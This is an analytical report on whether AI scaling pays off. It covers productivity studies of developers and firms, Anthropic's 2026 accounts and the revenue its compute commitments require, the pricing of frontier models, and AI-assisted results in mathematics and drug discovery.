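Programmers took up AI early, and researchers have tested them more than almost any other group. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises the first two results below, and METR (2026) gives the other three:

| Who the researchers tested | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Developers given one JavaScript task | 55.8% faster |
| 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company | 26% more productive on average |
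| Experienced open-source developers, early 2025 | 19% slower (range: 2% to 39% slower) |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% faster (range: 38% faster to 9% slower) |
| 47 newly recruited developers, from August 2025 | 4% faster (range: 15% faster to 9% slower) |

In the trial of 4,867 developers, the gain was mostly among junior developers, and senior ones who knew their code well sped up little or not at all. The developers in METR's early-2025 study also knew their projects well, and AI slowed them down, though they believed it had sped them up.

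METR considers its later results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and 30% to 50% of the developers said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them and does nothing for the other six. If the developer submits only those six, the study will show no gain, although AI saves 20% of the developer's time across all ten. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. It thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, but can't say by how much.

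Other methods give much larger numbers. In February 2026 METR estimated from 5,305 transcripts that seven of its own staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks they did with a coding agent. An AI model judged how long each task would have taken without help. Epoch AI has made similar estimates for engineers' work and warns that they are upper limits, because engineers without AI would build less or build something else. If an agent takes an hour to write a useful but optional tool that would have taken a day by hand, the estimate counts a full day of work, even if nobody would have built the tool without AI.

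Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in their review of AI coding assistants, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, while a typical study uses about five. Surveys of how developers feel are the most common evidence, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout. Field experiments that count completed code changes have found anything from no significant effect to a clear increase.

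Code is valuable only if people use it. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites Demirer and colleagues (2026), who found that software marketplaces gained more new applications without a matching rise in total use. This is evidence against the high elasticity behind Merali's 20%, at least for software. The paper also cites a study in which an AI assistant brought open-source projects more contributions but also more coordination work, as one would expect when only part of a job speeds up.

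### Firms and national statistics

The effects are harder to see in whole firms than in individual workers. *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% of the executives said it had no measurable effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

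Light use would explain much of that. Two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed during that time, it would save them 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, or under 4%. Adoption of agents is even lower, still below 10% in nearly every business department, according to The Decoder's report on Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

In March 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts found a similar pattern, with gains of about 30% in two specific uses but no link between AI and productivity across the economy (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

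US productivity has risen. The economy grew 2.2% in 2025 while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average of 1.4%, and that the economy was moving into a "harvest phase" for AI.

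The main problem with this reading is that the rise mostly began before generative AI spread, as Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. The four economists, all at the Federal Reserve Board, think AI has had a small effect on productivity growth so far, but they expect large and lasting effects later.

A rough calculation also suggests that AI accounts for at most part of the rise. The Economist reports that 41% of US workers used generative AI at work in November 2025. If each of them saved as much time as the executives in the example above, the country would have saved about 1.5% of its working hours. If workers turned all of that time into output, it would have added about half a percentage point a year to growth over the three years since ChatGPT's release, but growth in 2025 was 1.3 points above average.

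Such an effect is also hard to detect in the statistics. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* explains that the US national accounts have no separate line for AI. The paper's baseline estimate is that AI raises productivity, but this result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

In November 2026 the Stanford AI100 study, which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way." *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI's economic effect does not yet appear in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. The panel also thinks that scaling is running short of good data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The economic finding fits the evidence from the Federal Reserve and Goldman Sachs,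 but it describes what AI has done so far, and AI can be very useful in some jobs long before its effect shows up in national economic data.

### Why the gains are hard to see

Slow adoption is the simplest explanation. Baily, Byrne and colleagues point out that economies have historically been slow to integrate revolutionary technologies. Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom, quoted by Yicai, says that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet all had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years. Alex Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that experiments can also overstate what ordinary workers gain, because researchers often train participants to use the tool. If adoption is the main obstacle, national productivity should rise as more people use AI, even if the models stop improving, and the heaviest users should already be well ahead.

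Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase" refers to a different explanation, the J-curve. Firms first spend time and money training staff and redesigning work, which national accounts mostly treat as a cost even though it is an investment. If a firm of 100 people has five of them spend a year redesigning how it works, measured output falls by 5%. If the new system then makes all 100 people 15% more productive, measured output per person rises from 95% to 115% of its original level. That is a 21% increase, although the system improved productivity by only 15%. The J-curve therefore predicts weak productivity figures at first, then a rebound that exaggerates the improvement.

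This is hard to test early on, because a firm that is investing well and a firm that is wasting its money both look unproductive. The argument also depends on firms redesigning jobs and processes, but the consultancy Marsh, cited by Yicai, found that most firms add AI to existing ones. If so, they have made less of the hidden investment that would raise productivity later.

The gains may also be small because there are limits to what faster work is worth. The bottleneck formula predicts that even heavy users' gains will level off, and that better models will add little until they can take over new parts of the job. Shifts in spending can also limit the gains. As AI makes some services cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on services that AI hasn't sped up, such as care work, so those services increasingly determine average productivity. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.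 The flat quality in Merali's trial and the new applications that didn't raise total use both fit these limits better than they fit slow adoption.

But these limits depend on how much of a job a model can do, which has changed quickly. The Federal Reserve economists finished most of their analysis in June 2026, and the survey of executives covers earlier years. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which completed 21% and 41% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, came out later, so neither study can show how models this capable affect firms.

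## Do AI companies earn back what they spend on scaling?

Firms' payments to AI companies are much easier to count than the gains from using AI, which economists struggle to find in those firms' accounts. Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but spent slightly more than it took in. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing. Whether it can earn that back depends on how fast sales grow and how long customers will pay extra for the newest model.

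### What scaling costs

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million and expect the next runs to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies. A $500 million run is a small part of a developer's spending at that scale, about 5% of the quarter's total.

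The rest pays for serving customers and for research. Epoch AI estimated that experiments took nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If that share still holds, a $500 million training run comes with about $4.5 billion of experiments, so developing the model costs about $5 billion.

Developers rent many of their chips from cloud companies, which pay for the data centres up front. The Bank of England warned in November 2026, as Reuters reported, that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. They also fund data centres from the profits of their older businesses, so their total capital spending is higher. If they repaid the $300 billion in equal annual instalments over five years at 5% interest, each instalment would be about $69 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

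Five years is a reasonable period because chips lose value quickly. They can run for longer, but newer chips do the same work more cheaply. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the owner of an older chip has to cut the rent by 29% a year to compete:

| Age of the chip | Rent, as a share of the first year's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% |
| 3 years | 36% |
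| 5 years | 19% |
| 10 years | 3% |

Over five years, the owner collects about 2.8 times the first year's rent, instead of the five times it would collect if rent stayed flat. A chip shortage slows the decline in rent. Anthropic told investors that compute on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, so owners with spare chips in 2026 could probably charge more than the table implies.

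### What the accounts show

Anthropic published its third-quarter results shortly before it sold shares to the public. The table uses figures from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and from Sacra, whose ratio of revenue to compute implies the second-quarter compute bill:

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
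| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in three months, but its compute bill rose about 77%, and it made a loss. The company mainly blames the loss on the $5 billion it spent on expensive short-term compute. Paying 12% less for that compute would have eliminated the loss. The quarter's results also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

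The adjusted margin leaves out those charges and the shares Anthropic pays its staff. Leaving out the donations is reasonable, but paying staff in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders. The margin is about 8% if only the donations are left out.

Much larger losses appeared in the headlines. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion is an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that investors can convert into shares. When the company's value rises, the notes become more valuable, and accountants record the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over those nine months, compared with a $2 billion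 outflow a year earlier.

In 2025, the latest period with comparable figures for OpenAI, the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic spent $1.03 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, says the journalist Ed Zitron reported OpenAI's figures from its audited statement and the Financial Times verified them.

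That comparison is unfair to OpenAI, because AI companies' finances can change a lot in a year. Anthropic spent roughly $1.70 on compute alone for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and 57 cents in the same months of 2026. Google is harder to judge because its parent company, Alphabet, does not publish separate accounts for the Gemini models.

A company can also report a loss every year while each of its models pays for itself. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $3 billion the next year, after running costs. If the company spends $5 billion that year on training a successor, it reports a $2 billion loss, even though the first model returned three times its cost. The successor then has to earn more than $5 billion to make a profit, and the one after that more still. OpenAI's 2025 loss is therefore weak evidence that scaling doesn't pay, but it does mean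 OpenAI needs its later models to earn much more.

### How much revenue the commitments require

Anthropic has $895.4 billion of commitments, of which $70 billion falls due within 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments.

Anthropic looks able to cover its costs over the next year. Its costs other than compute and donations were about $5.6 billion in the third quarter, or $23 billion a year. With the $70 billion added, it would need about $93 billion in revenue to break even. Sales over the next four quarters would reach that if they grew 13% a quarter, compared with 47% in the latest quarter. Even if the other costs doubled, growth of about 22% a quarter would be enough. This assumes that Anthropic buys little compute beyond what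 it has already committed to.

For the later years, the annual revenue needed to break even is

R = K / (T × m)

where K is the commitment, T is the number of years over which Anthropic pays it, and m is the share of revenue left after every cost except compute. In the third quarter, m was about two-thirds, leaving out the donations. The table shows what the $895.4 billion requires if Anthropic spreads the payments evenly:

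| Years of payments | Revenue needed per year, m = 2/3 | Revenue needed per year, m = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $269 billion | $358 billion |
| 7 | $192 billion | $256 billion |
| 10 | $134 billion | $179 billion |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year. To earn back what it spends on scaling, its sales would have to reach two to five times that amount and stay there.

22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, has examined whether computing capacity could bring in that much. It estimates 2026 revenue of $45 billion for Anthropic, assuming the company averages 2 gigawatts of capacity, keeps it 60% busy, and sells half of the output to customers at $1.75 per million tokens. With 7 gigawatts and a price of $1.00, Anthropic could take in over $200 billion, but each gigawatt would have to produce about 2.2 times as many tokens as in 2026. At 50 cents, revenue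 would be about $100 billion. The 2026 estimate already looks low, since Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in nine months.

Anthropic can leave some of its contracts early. It rents chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. If demand fell, Anthropic could give notice and pay about $3.75 billion more, instead of up to $45 billion. SpaceX therefore carries most of the risk of falling demand in this deal, though Anthropic still carries that risk in any contract it can't leave.

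Investors are counting on much more than breaking even. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic's mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. Sales would have to grow by 50% to 65% a year to reach that revenue. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares opened 34% above the offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

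### How long a model has to stay ahead

The training bill is easier to recover if a model stays ahead for longer. A model that costs F to develop, earns a gross margin g and stays ahead for T years needs annual sales of F / (g × T) to repay its cost. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports projections in which Anthropic's gross margin rises from about 50% to 77% by 2028. At 50%, the sales needed are:

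| Development cost | Ahead for 41 days | Ahead for six months | Ahead for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (a current training run alone) | $9 billion a year | $2 billion a year | $0.5 billion a year |
| $5 billion (the same run with experiments) | $89 billion a year | $20 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| $10 billion (the most expensive expected run, alone) | $178 billion a year | $40 billion a year | $10 billion a year |

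The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) found in *The AI Colander* that a frontier model keeps the top place for about 41 days. Customers also move on quickly. In *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, Cawley (2026) reports data from Vercel, which hosts web applications, showing that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old.

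The 41-day column is too pessimistic, though, because a model doesn't stop earning the day a rival passes it, and a customer who replaces one Claude model with the next stays with Anthropic. The sales Anthropic needs depend on how often it has to pay for a new model to keep that customer. If it spends $5 billion on a new model every six months, it needs $20 billion of sales a year to earn that back at a 50% margin, or $13 billion at 77%. Its sales are already more than three times the larger amount.

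### Do customers pay for the best model?

Developers seem to favor better models less strongly than they did a year ago. In October 2026, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported an estimate that a 10-point lead in measured intelligence brings a model about 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% in late 2025.

We can roughly value that change by assuming that revenue rises in step with traffic. A 20% increase on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate is about $13.6 billion a year, or $6.8 billion at a 50% margin. A six-month lead would earn $3.4 billion, less than the $5 billion it may cost to develop a model. At the 2025 rate, the same lead would have earned almost $12 billion, enough to repay a $10 billion run.

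EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) points out that the estimate doesn't prove that intelligence caused the traffic. The estimate also measures traffic, not customers, and traffic is a poor guide to spending. A developer who sends routine work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one may generate most of their traffic on the cheap model but spend more on the expensive one.

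*Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) found that about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, go to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% to models that cost $5 or more. Selland was testing the business scholar Clayton Christensen's idea that market leaders eventually offer more performance than most customers will pay for, but concluded that six weeks of data couldn't settle it. Tunguz calculates that the six models that handle most of the tokens deliver about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of Claude Fable 5's cost.

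According to the Chinese technology site ifanr, OpenRouter's annual report shows that open-weight models handle 78% of tokens, but closed models receive nearly three-quarters of the spending. So customers pay roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones, on average. OpenRouter's data probably understate spending on the best models, since a large firm that has settled on Claude or GPT has little reason to buy it through a service built for switching between models.

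Customers might still pay for a more expensive model if it fails less often. According to The Rundown AI, Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If, for example, Opus costs $2 a task and Ergo 20 cents, Ergo saves $180 on 100 tasks but fails 20 more of them. Opus is then cheaper overall if each failure costs more than $9 to fix, which is nine minutes of work for a programmer who costs $60 an hour.

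But if a program can check the results, the customer can try Ergo first and send only its 35 failures to Opus. This cuts the bill from $200 to $90, and the customer should finish at least as many tasks. Anthropic's income from this customer falls from $200 to $70. A cheap rival can therefore eliminate most of a frontier model's revenue without performing as well, at least in work that software can check.

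Some customers also can't turn a better model into more finished work. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks most of the developers who had used it in Anthropic's coding agent went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used this as a natural experiment. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports that the rate at which developers got their changes accepted barely moved. Five model upgrades in 2026 brought no reliable increase either, while adopting a coding agent had a much larger effect. The interruption was short, and a count of accepted changes ignores their size and quality. Still, a manager who saw those figures would find it hard to justify paying much more for the better model.

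People who use chatbots for everyday questions may have even less reason to pay. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati report in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that ChatGPT usage once surged after every big upgrade, but that some staff later noticed a worrying change in how users responded to improvements. One would expect this for needs that Fogelson and colleagues call bounded. Someone who already gets good recipes from a chatbot won't notice a better model.

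### New uses for each generation

The best reply is that each generation of models can do jobs that no customer would have bought from the one before, and developers earn their premium on those new jobs while the old ones become cheap.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that traffic on OpenRouter grew 46-fold, from 5.4 trillion tokens a week in early December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. Agents accounted for most of the growth, and their share of tokens rose from 19% to 79%. The average price of a paid token fell 84% over the year, according to ifanr. If paid tokens grew as fast as all tokens, customers' spending still rose about sevenfold.

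Token use has grown faster than the amount of work the models do, because an agent may re-read its own work dozens or hundreds of times. Providers charge less for re-reading, which is one reason the average price fell. The sevenfold rise in spending is a better measure, although some of it reflects OpenRouter's own growth.

Anthropic's accounts show the same pattern. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so heavier use must have added about $6 billion. This fits an earlier finding, quoted by Tunguz (2025), that even drastic price differences did not fully shift demand and that closed providers kept their pricing power for the most important applications.

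But companies need new uses every year to keep their revenue from falling. If the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, as Tunguz estimates, a use that brings in $1 billion today will bring in $100 million next year unless customers use ten times as much.

A company also seems to grow more slowly when its models fall behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes much of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. People disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Others blame the season, since customers may use less AI in summer. If Mowshowitz is right, better models do bring in revenue, but much of it is taken from rivals, so the industry as a whole earns less from a new model than its developer does.

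### Borrowing and circular financing

The Bank of England is concerned that lenders and investors have already paid for profits that may not arrive. According to Reuters, its November 2026 Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The report also described share prices as "stretched" on some measures, even after recent falls, and dependent on AI delivering the expected profits.

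Financing is circular when a supplier funds its own customer. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, though nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. If this raises its share price, it can borrow more easily to build more data centres. This can be sensible, because the supplier is in effect accepting shares as payment. But it makes demand look stronger than it is, and if the developer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its customer.

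OpenAI paid nearly half of its $34 billion in 2025 costs to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply its chips.

Anthropic's bank balance is good evidence that most of its revenue is not circular. Mowshowitz notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. If it had been paying its suppliers mainly with money they had invested in it, most of that money would be gone. Customers have covered nearly all of its costs. Some of them may be start-ups spending investors' money, but PitchBook puts the share of Anthropic's business from enterprises at 80%. The same argument doesn't apply to OpenAI in 2025, when investors had to cover an operating loss of almost $21 billion.

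Optimists can also point out that developers still pay extra for compute at short notice, which would be strange if the industry had built too many data centres. This is a good argument that there aren't too many in 2026, but a weaker one about the data centres companies are building now, because chips may no longer be scarce when those open.

The investor Howard Marks thinks people may be underestimating AI's business potential but that the infrastructure could take about ten years to pay off, EconoTimes reports. Borrowers may not have that long, because on the figures above, a chip bought in 2026 would rent for about 3% of its original price by then. The buildings and grid connections would last, but their owners would have to replace the chips at least once before the payoff, probably with more borrowed money. Lenders could lose patience and stop the spending before then, even if Marks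 is right.

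## Does scaling produce more scientific discovery?

A discovery can be very valuable even if the company whose model made it earns nothing. The evidence that better models make more discoveries is strongest in mathematics, where AI went from a ten-problem trial in February 2026 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The evidence is much weaker in biology and medicine, mainly because laboratories and hospitals can't test ideas as fast as models produce them.

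### Mathematics in 2026

The trial in February was First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. By July, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant contributions to mathematics on their own. One was a result on the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question in geometry. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the result came from a general-purpose reasoning model rather than one built for mathematics.

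In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced new results on ten open problems. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find them cost about $2,000.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given the model. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from one prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation.

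Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for frontier mathematics, and they very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

That range excludes the cost of failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 problems cost as much to attempt, the total was $0.4 million to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the roughly 234 full solutions. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem can take.

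On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from its predicted value. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So this was a collaboration with an expert, unlike most of the October results.

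### Did the results arrive at a threshold?

OpenAI's account suggests that scaling has led to mathematical discoveries. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said groundbreaking mathematical results began at a pretraining loss of about 0.76. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, adds that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once loss fell below 0.8. On this account, a fall of about 0.04 separated a model with impressive abilities from one that regularly solved open problems.

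As with other long tasks, small gains per step can add up to a jump like this. For proofs of 50 steps, all of which must be right:

| Chance of getting a step right | Chance of a complete proof | Problems solved out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 21 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 308 |
| 98% | 36% | 1,457 |

The error rate falls fivefold from the first row to the last, and the number of solved problems rises about 70-fold. The true curve should be less steep, because real problems differ in length and models can go back and fix mistakes.

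OpenAI also tried many more problems. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that the ten results in August came from about 500 attempts, a success rate of 2%. If that is right, the 23-fold rise in full solutions by October came from trying eight times as many problems and succeeding about three times as often. A threefold improvement in two months is fast, but much less abrupt than a jump from ten results to hundreds.

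These rates are hard to compare because the problems and the compute per problem differed. Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a success rate of 45%, compared with 9% in October, but the lower rate doesn't show that the model had become worse. OpenAI had also used swarms of 10,000 agents on earlier work, and the October budgets were too small for that.

Ability probably grew fairly smoothly while finished proofs arrived in a burst. The loss figure is therefore a poor predictor of the next burst, especially since the results also depended on reinforcement learning and on OpenAI's decision to try thousands of problems.

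### Why checking matters so much

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. A developer can therefore run a model on thousands of problems and discard the failures. Without such a check, experts have to read every attempt. In October 2025, OpenAI faced a backlash after some of its researchers touted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5 that had not been properly checked.

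The cost of a correct result is

(g + v) / p

where g is the cost of generating one attempt, v is the cost of checking it and p is the chance that it is correct. With invented but plausible numbers, cheaper generation has very different effects in mathematics and medicine:

| | Generate (g) | Check (v) | Chance of success (p) | Cost per success | Cost if g falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
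| Mathematics | $500 | $10 | 6% | $8,500 | $1,000 |
| Drug development | $5 million | $100 million | 10% | $1,050 million | $1,005 million |

In the drug example, making candidates ten times cheaper saves only 4%, while raising the chance of success from 10% to 15% would save a third. Better models therefore help medicine mainly if they can predict what will work in patients, which is much harder to learn than how to produce plausible molecules.

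Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people must still confirm that this is the statement they care about (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). For the Riemann hypothesis this was quick, because the statement is short and uses definitions that mathematicians had already agreed on. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers within a day, according to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In the October release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote four days later, nobody had yet compared the statements in the code with the original problems.

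A proof can also be certain but of little use. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians usually value a proof for the ideas it gives them, and they can't yet get many from this one.

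Practical value is smaller still. One of October's most important results shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spread out, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues rate the result's significance as unprecedented and its practical use as "none". It makes some algorithms deterministic, but the randomised versions were already fast. Mathematics is the clearest evidence that scaling produces discoveries, but it is weak evidence that those discoveries will soon pay for the scaling.

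Hardly any other science has an equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in response to the Riemann proof that superintelligence was arriving, but 虎嗅网 reports that he listed specialist know-how, pipelines and experiments as the remaining gaps. Those gaps are large in laboratory sciences.

When predictions are hard to check, scaling can produce far more candidates than confirmed discoveries, as it has in materials research. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which they judged about 380,000 stable. Their model's errors fell along a power law as its training data grew, as language models' errors do. But other laboratories had independently made only 736 of the predicted crystals, about 0.2% of the stable ones.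 The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of materials that were at once new, credible and useful.

### Which parts of drug discovery AI shortens

Developing a drug starts with choosing a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials mostly test whether the drug is safe in people, Phase 2 whether it seems to work, and Phase 3 whether it works in a large group. AI mainly speeds up the steps before the animal tests. The trials take years because doctors have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them.

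Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is the best test case so far. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. The company says this took about 18 months and estimates that conventional methods take two and a half to four years. It settled on the molecule in early 2021.

The Phase 2a trial, published by Xu and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because each group had only about 18 patients and the margins of error overlapped.

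Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, which means 2029 or 2030, about nine years after the company chose the molecule. Even an AI system that designed the molecule instantly would not shorten those nine years. Saving one to two and a half years at the start therefore shortens the whole process by roughly a tenth to a fifth.

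Rentosertib also provides little evidence about scaling. Insilico designed it before ChatGPT existed, with specialised models that used a tiny fraction of today's frontier compute, so its slow progress is no evidence against the models of 2026. Any drug that those models design will still be in trials in the 2030s.

### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

If AI chose better molecules, more of them should survive the trials. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) counted the results up to the end of 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* The table compares them with industry averages for 2011 to 2020 from the trade association BIO:

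| Stage | Industry average | AI-derived drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Phase 3 | 58% | too few to say |
| Regulator's review | 91% | too few to say |

At the industry's success rates, a drug that enters Phase 1 has about an 8% chance of approval. If the Phase 1 improvement is real and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 13%. If the Phase 2 figure also holds, it rises to 18%, which would more than double the number of approved drugs from the same number of candidates.

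The Phase 1 result is fairly strong. It suggests that AI is good at designing molecules with the right chemical properties, which laboratories can measure quickly, giving models data to learn from. But companies may also have started with well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely.

Phase 2 matters more because most drugs fail there, but ten drugs are too few to judge the success rate. The 95% confidence interval around the observed 40% runs from 12% to 74%, so the true rate could easily be below the industry's 29%. Drugs usually fail at this stage because the target was wrong or the disease works differently from what researchers thought, and a better molecule doesn't fix either problem.

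Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though screening and making molecules had become vastly cheaper. To explain this, Scannell and Bosley calculated in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that improving the correlation between a laboratory test and the outcome in patients by 0.1 can be as useful as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. If they are right, AI would help most by replacing poor tests with better ones, and a model can only learn to do so from data on patient outcomes.

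### What made AlphaFold work

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is the usual example of AI transforming a science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and working out that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the sequence of amino acids. In 2020 it won CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published, and its accuracy often rivalled that of experiments. Biologists now routinely use its successors and its free database of over 200 million predicted structures, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

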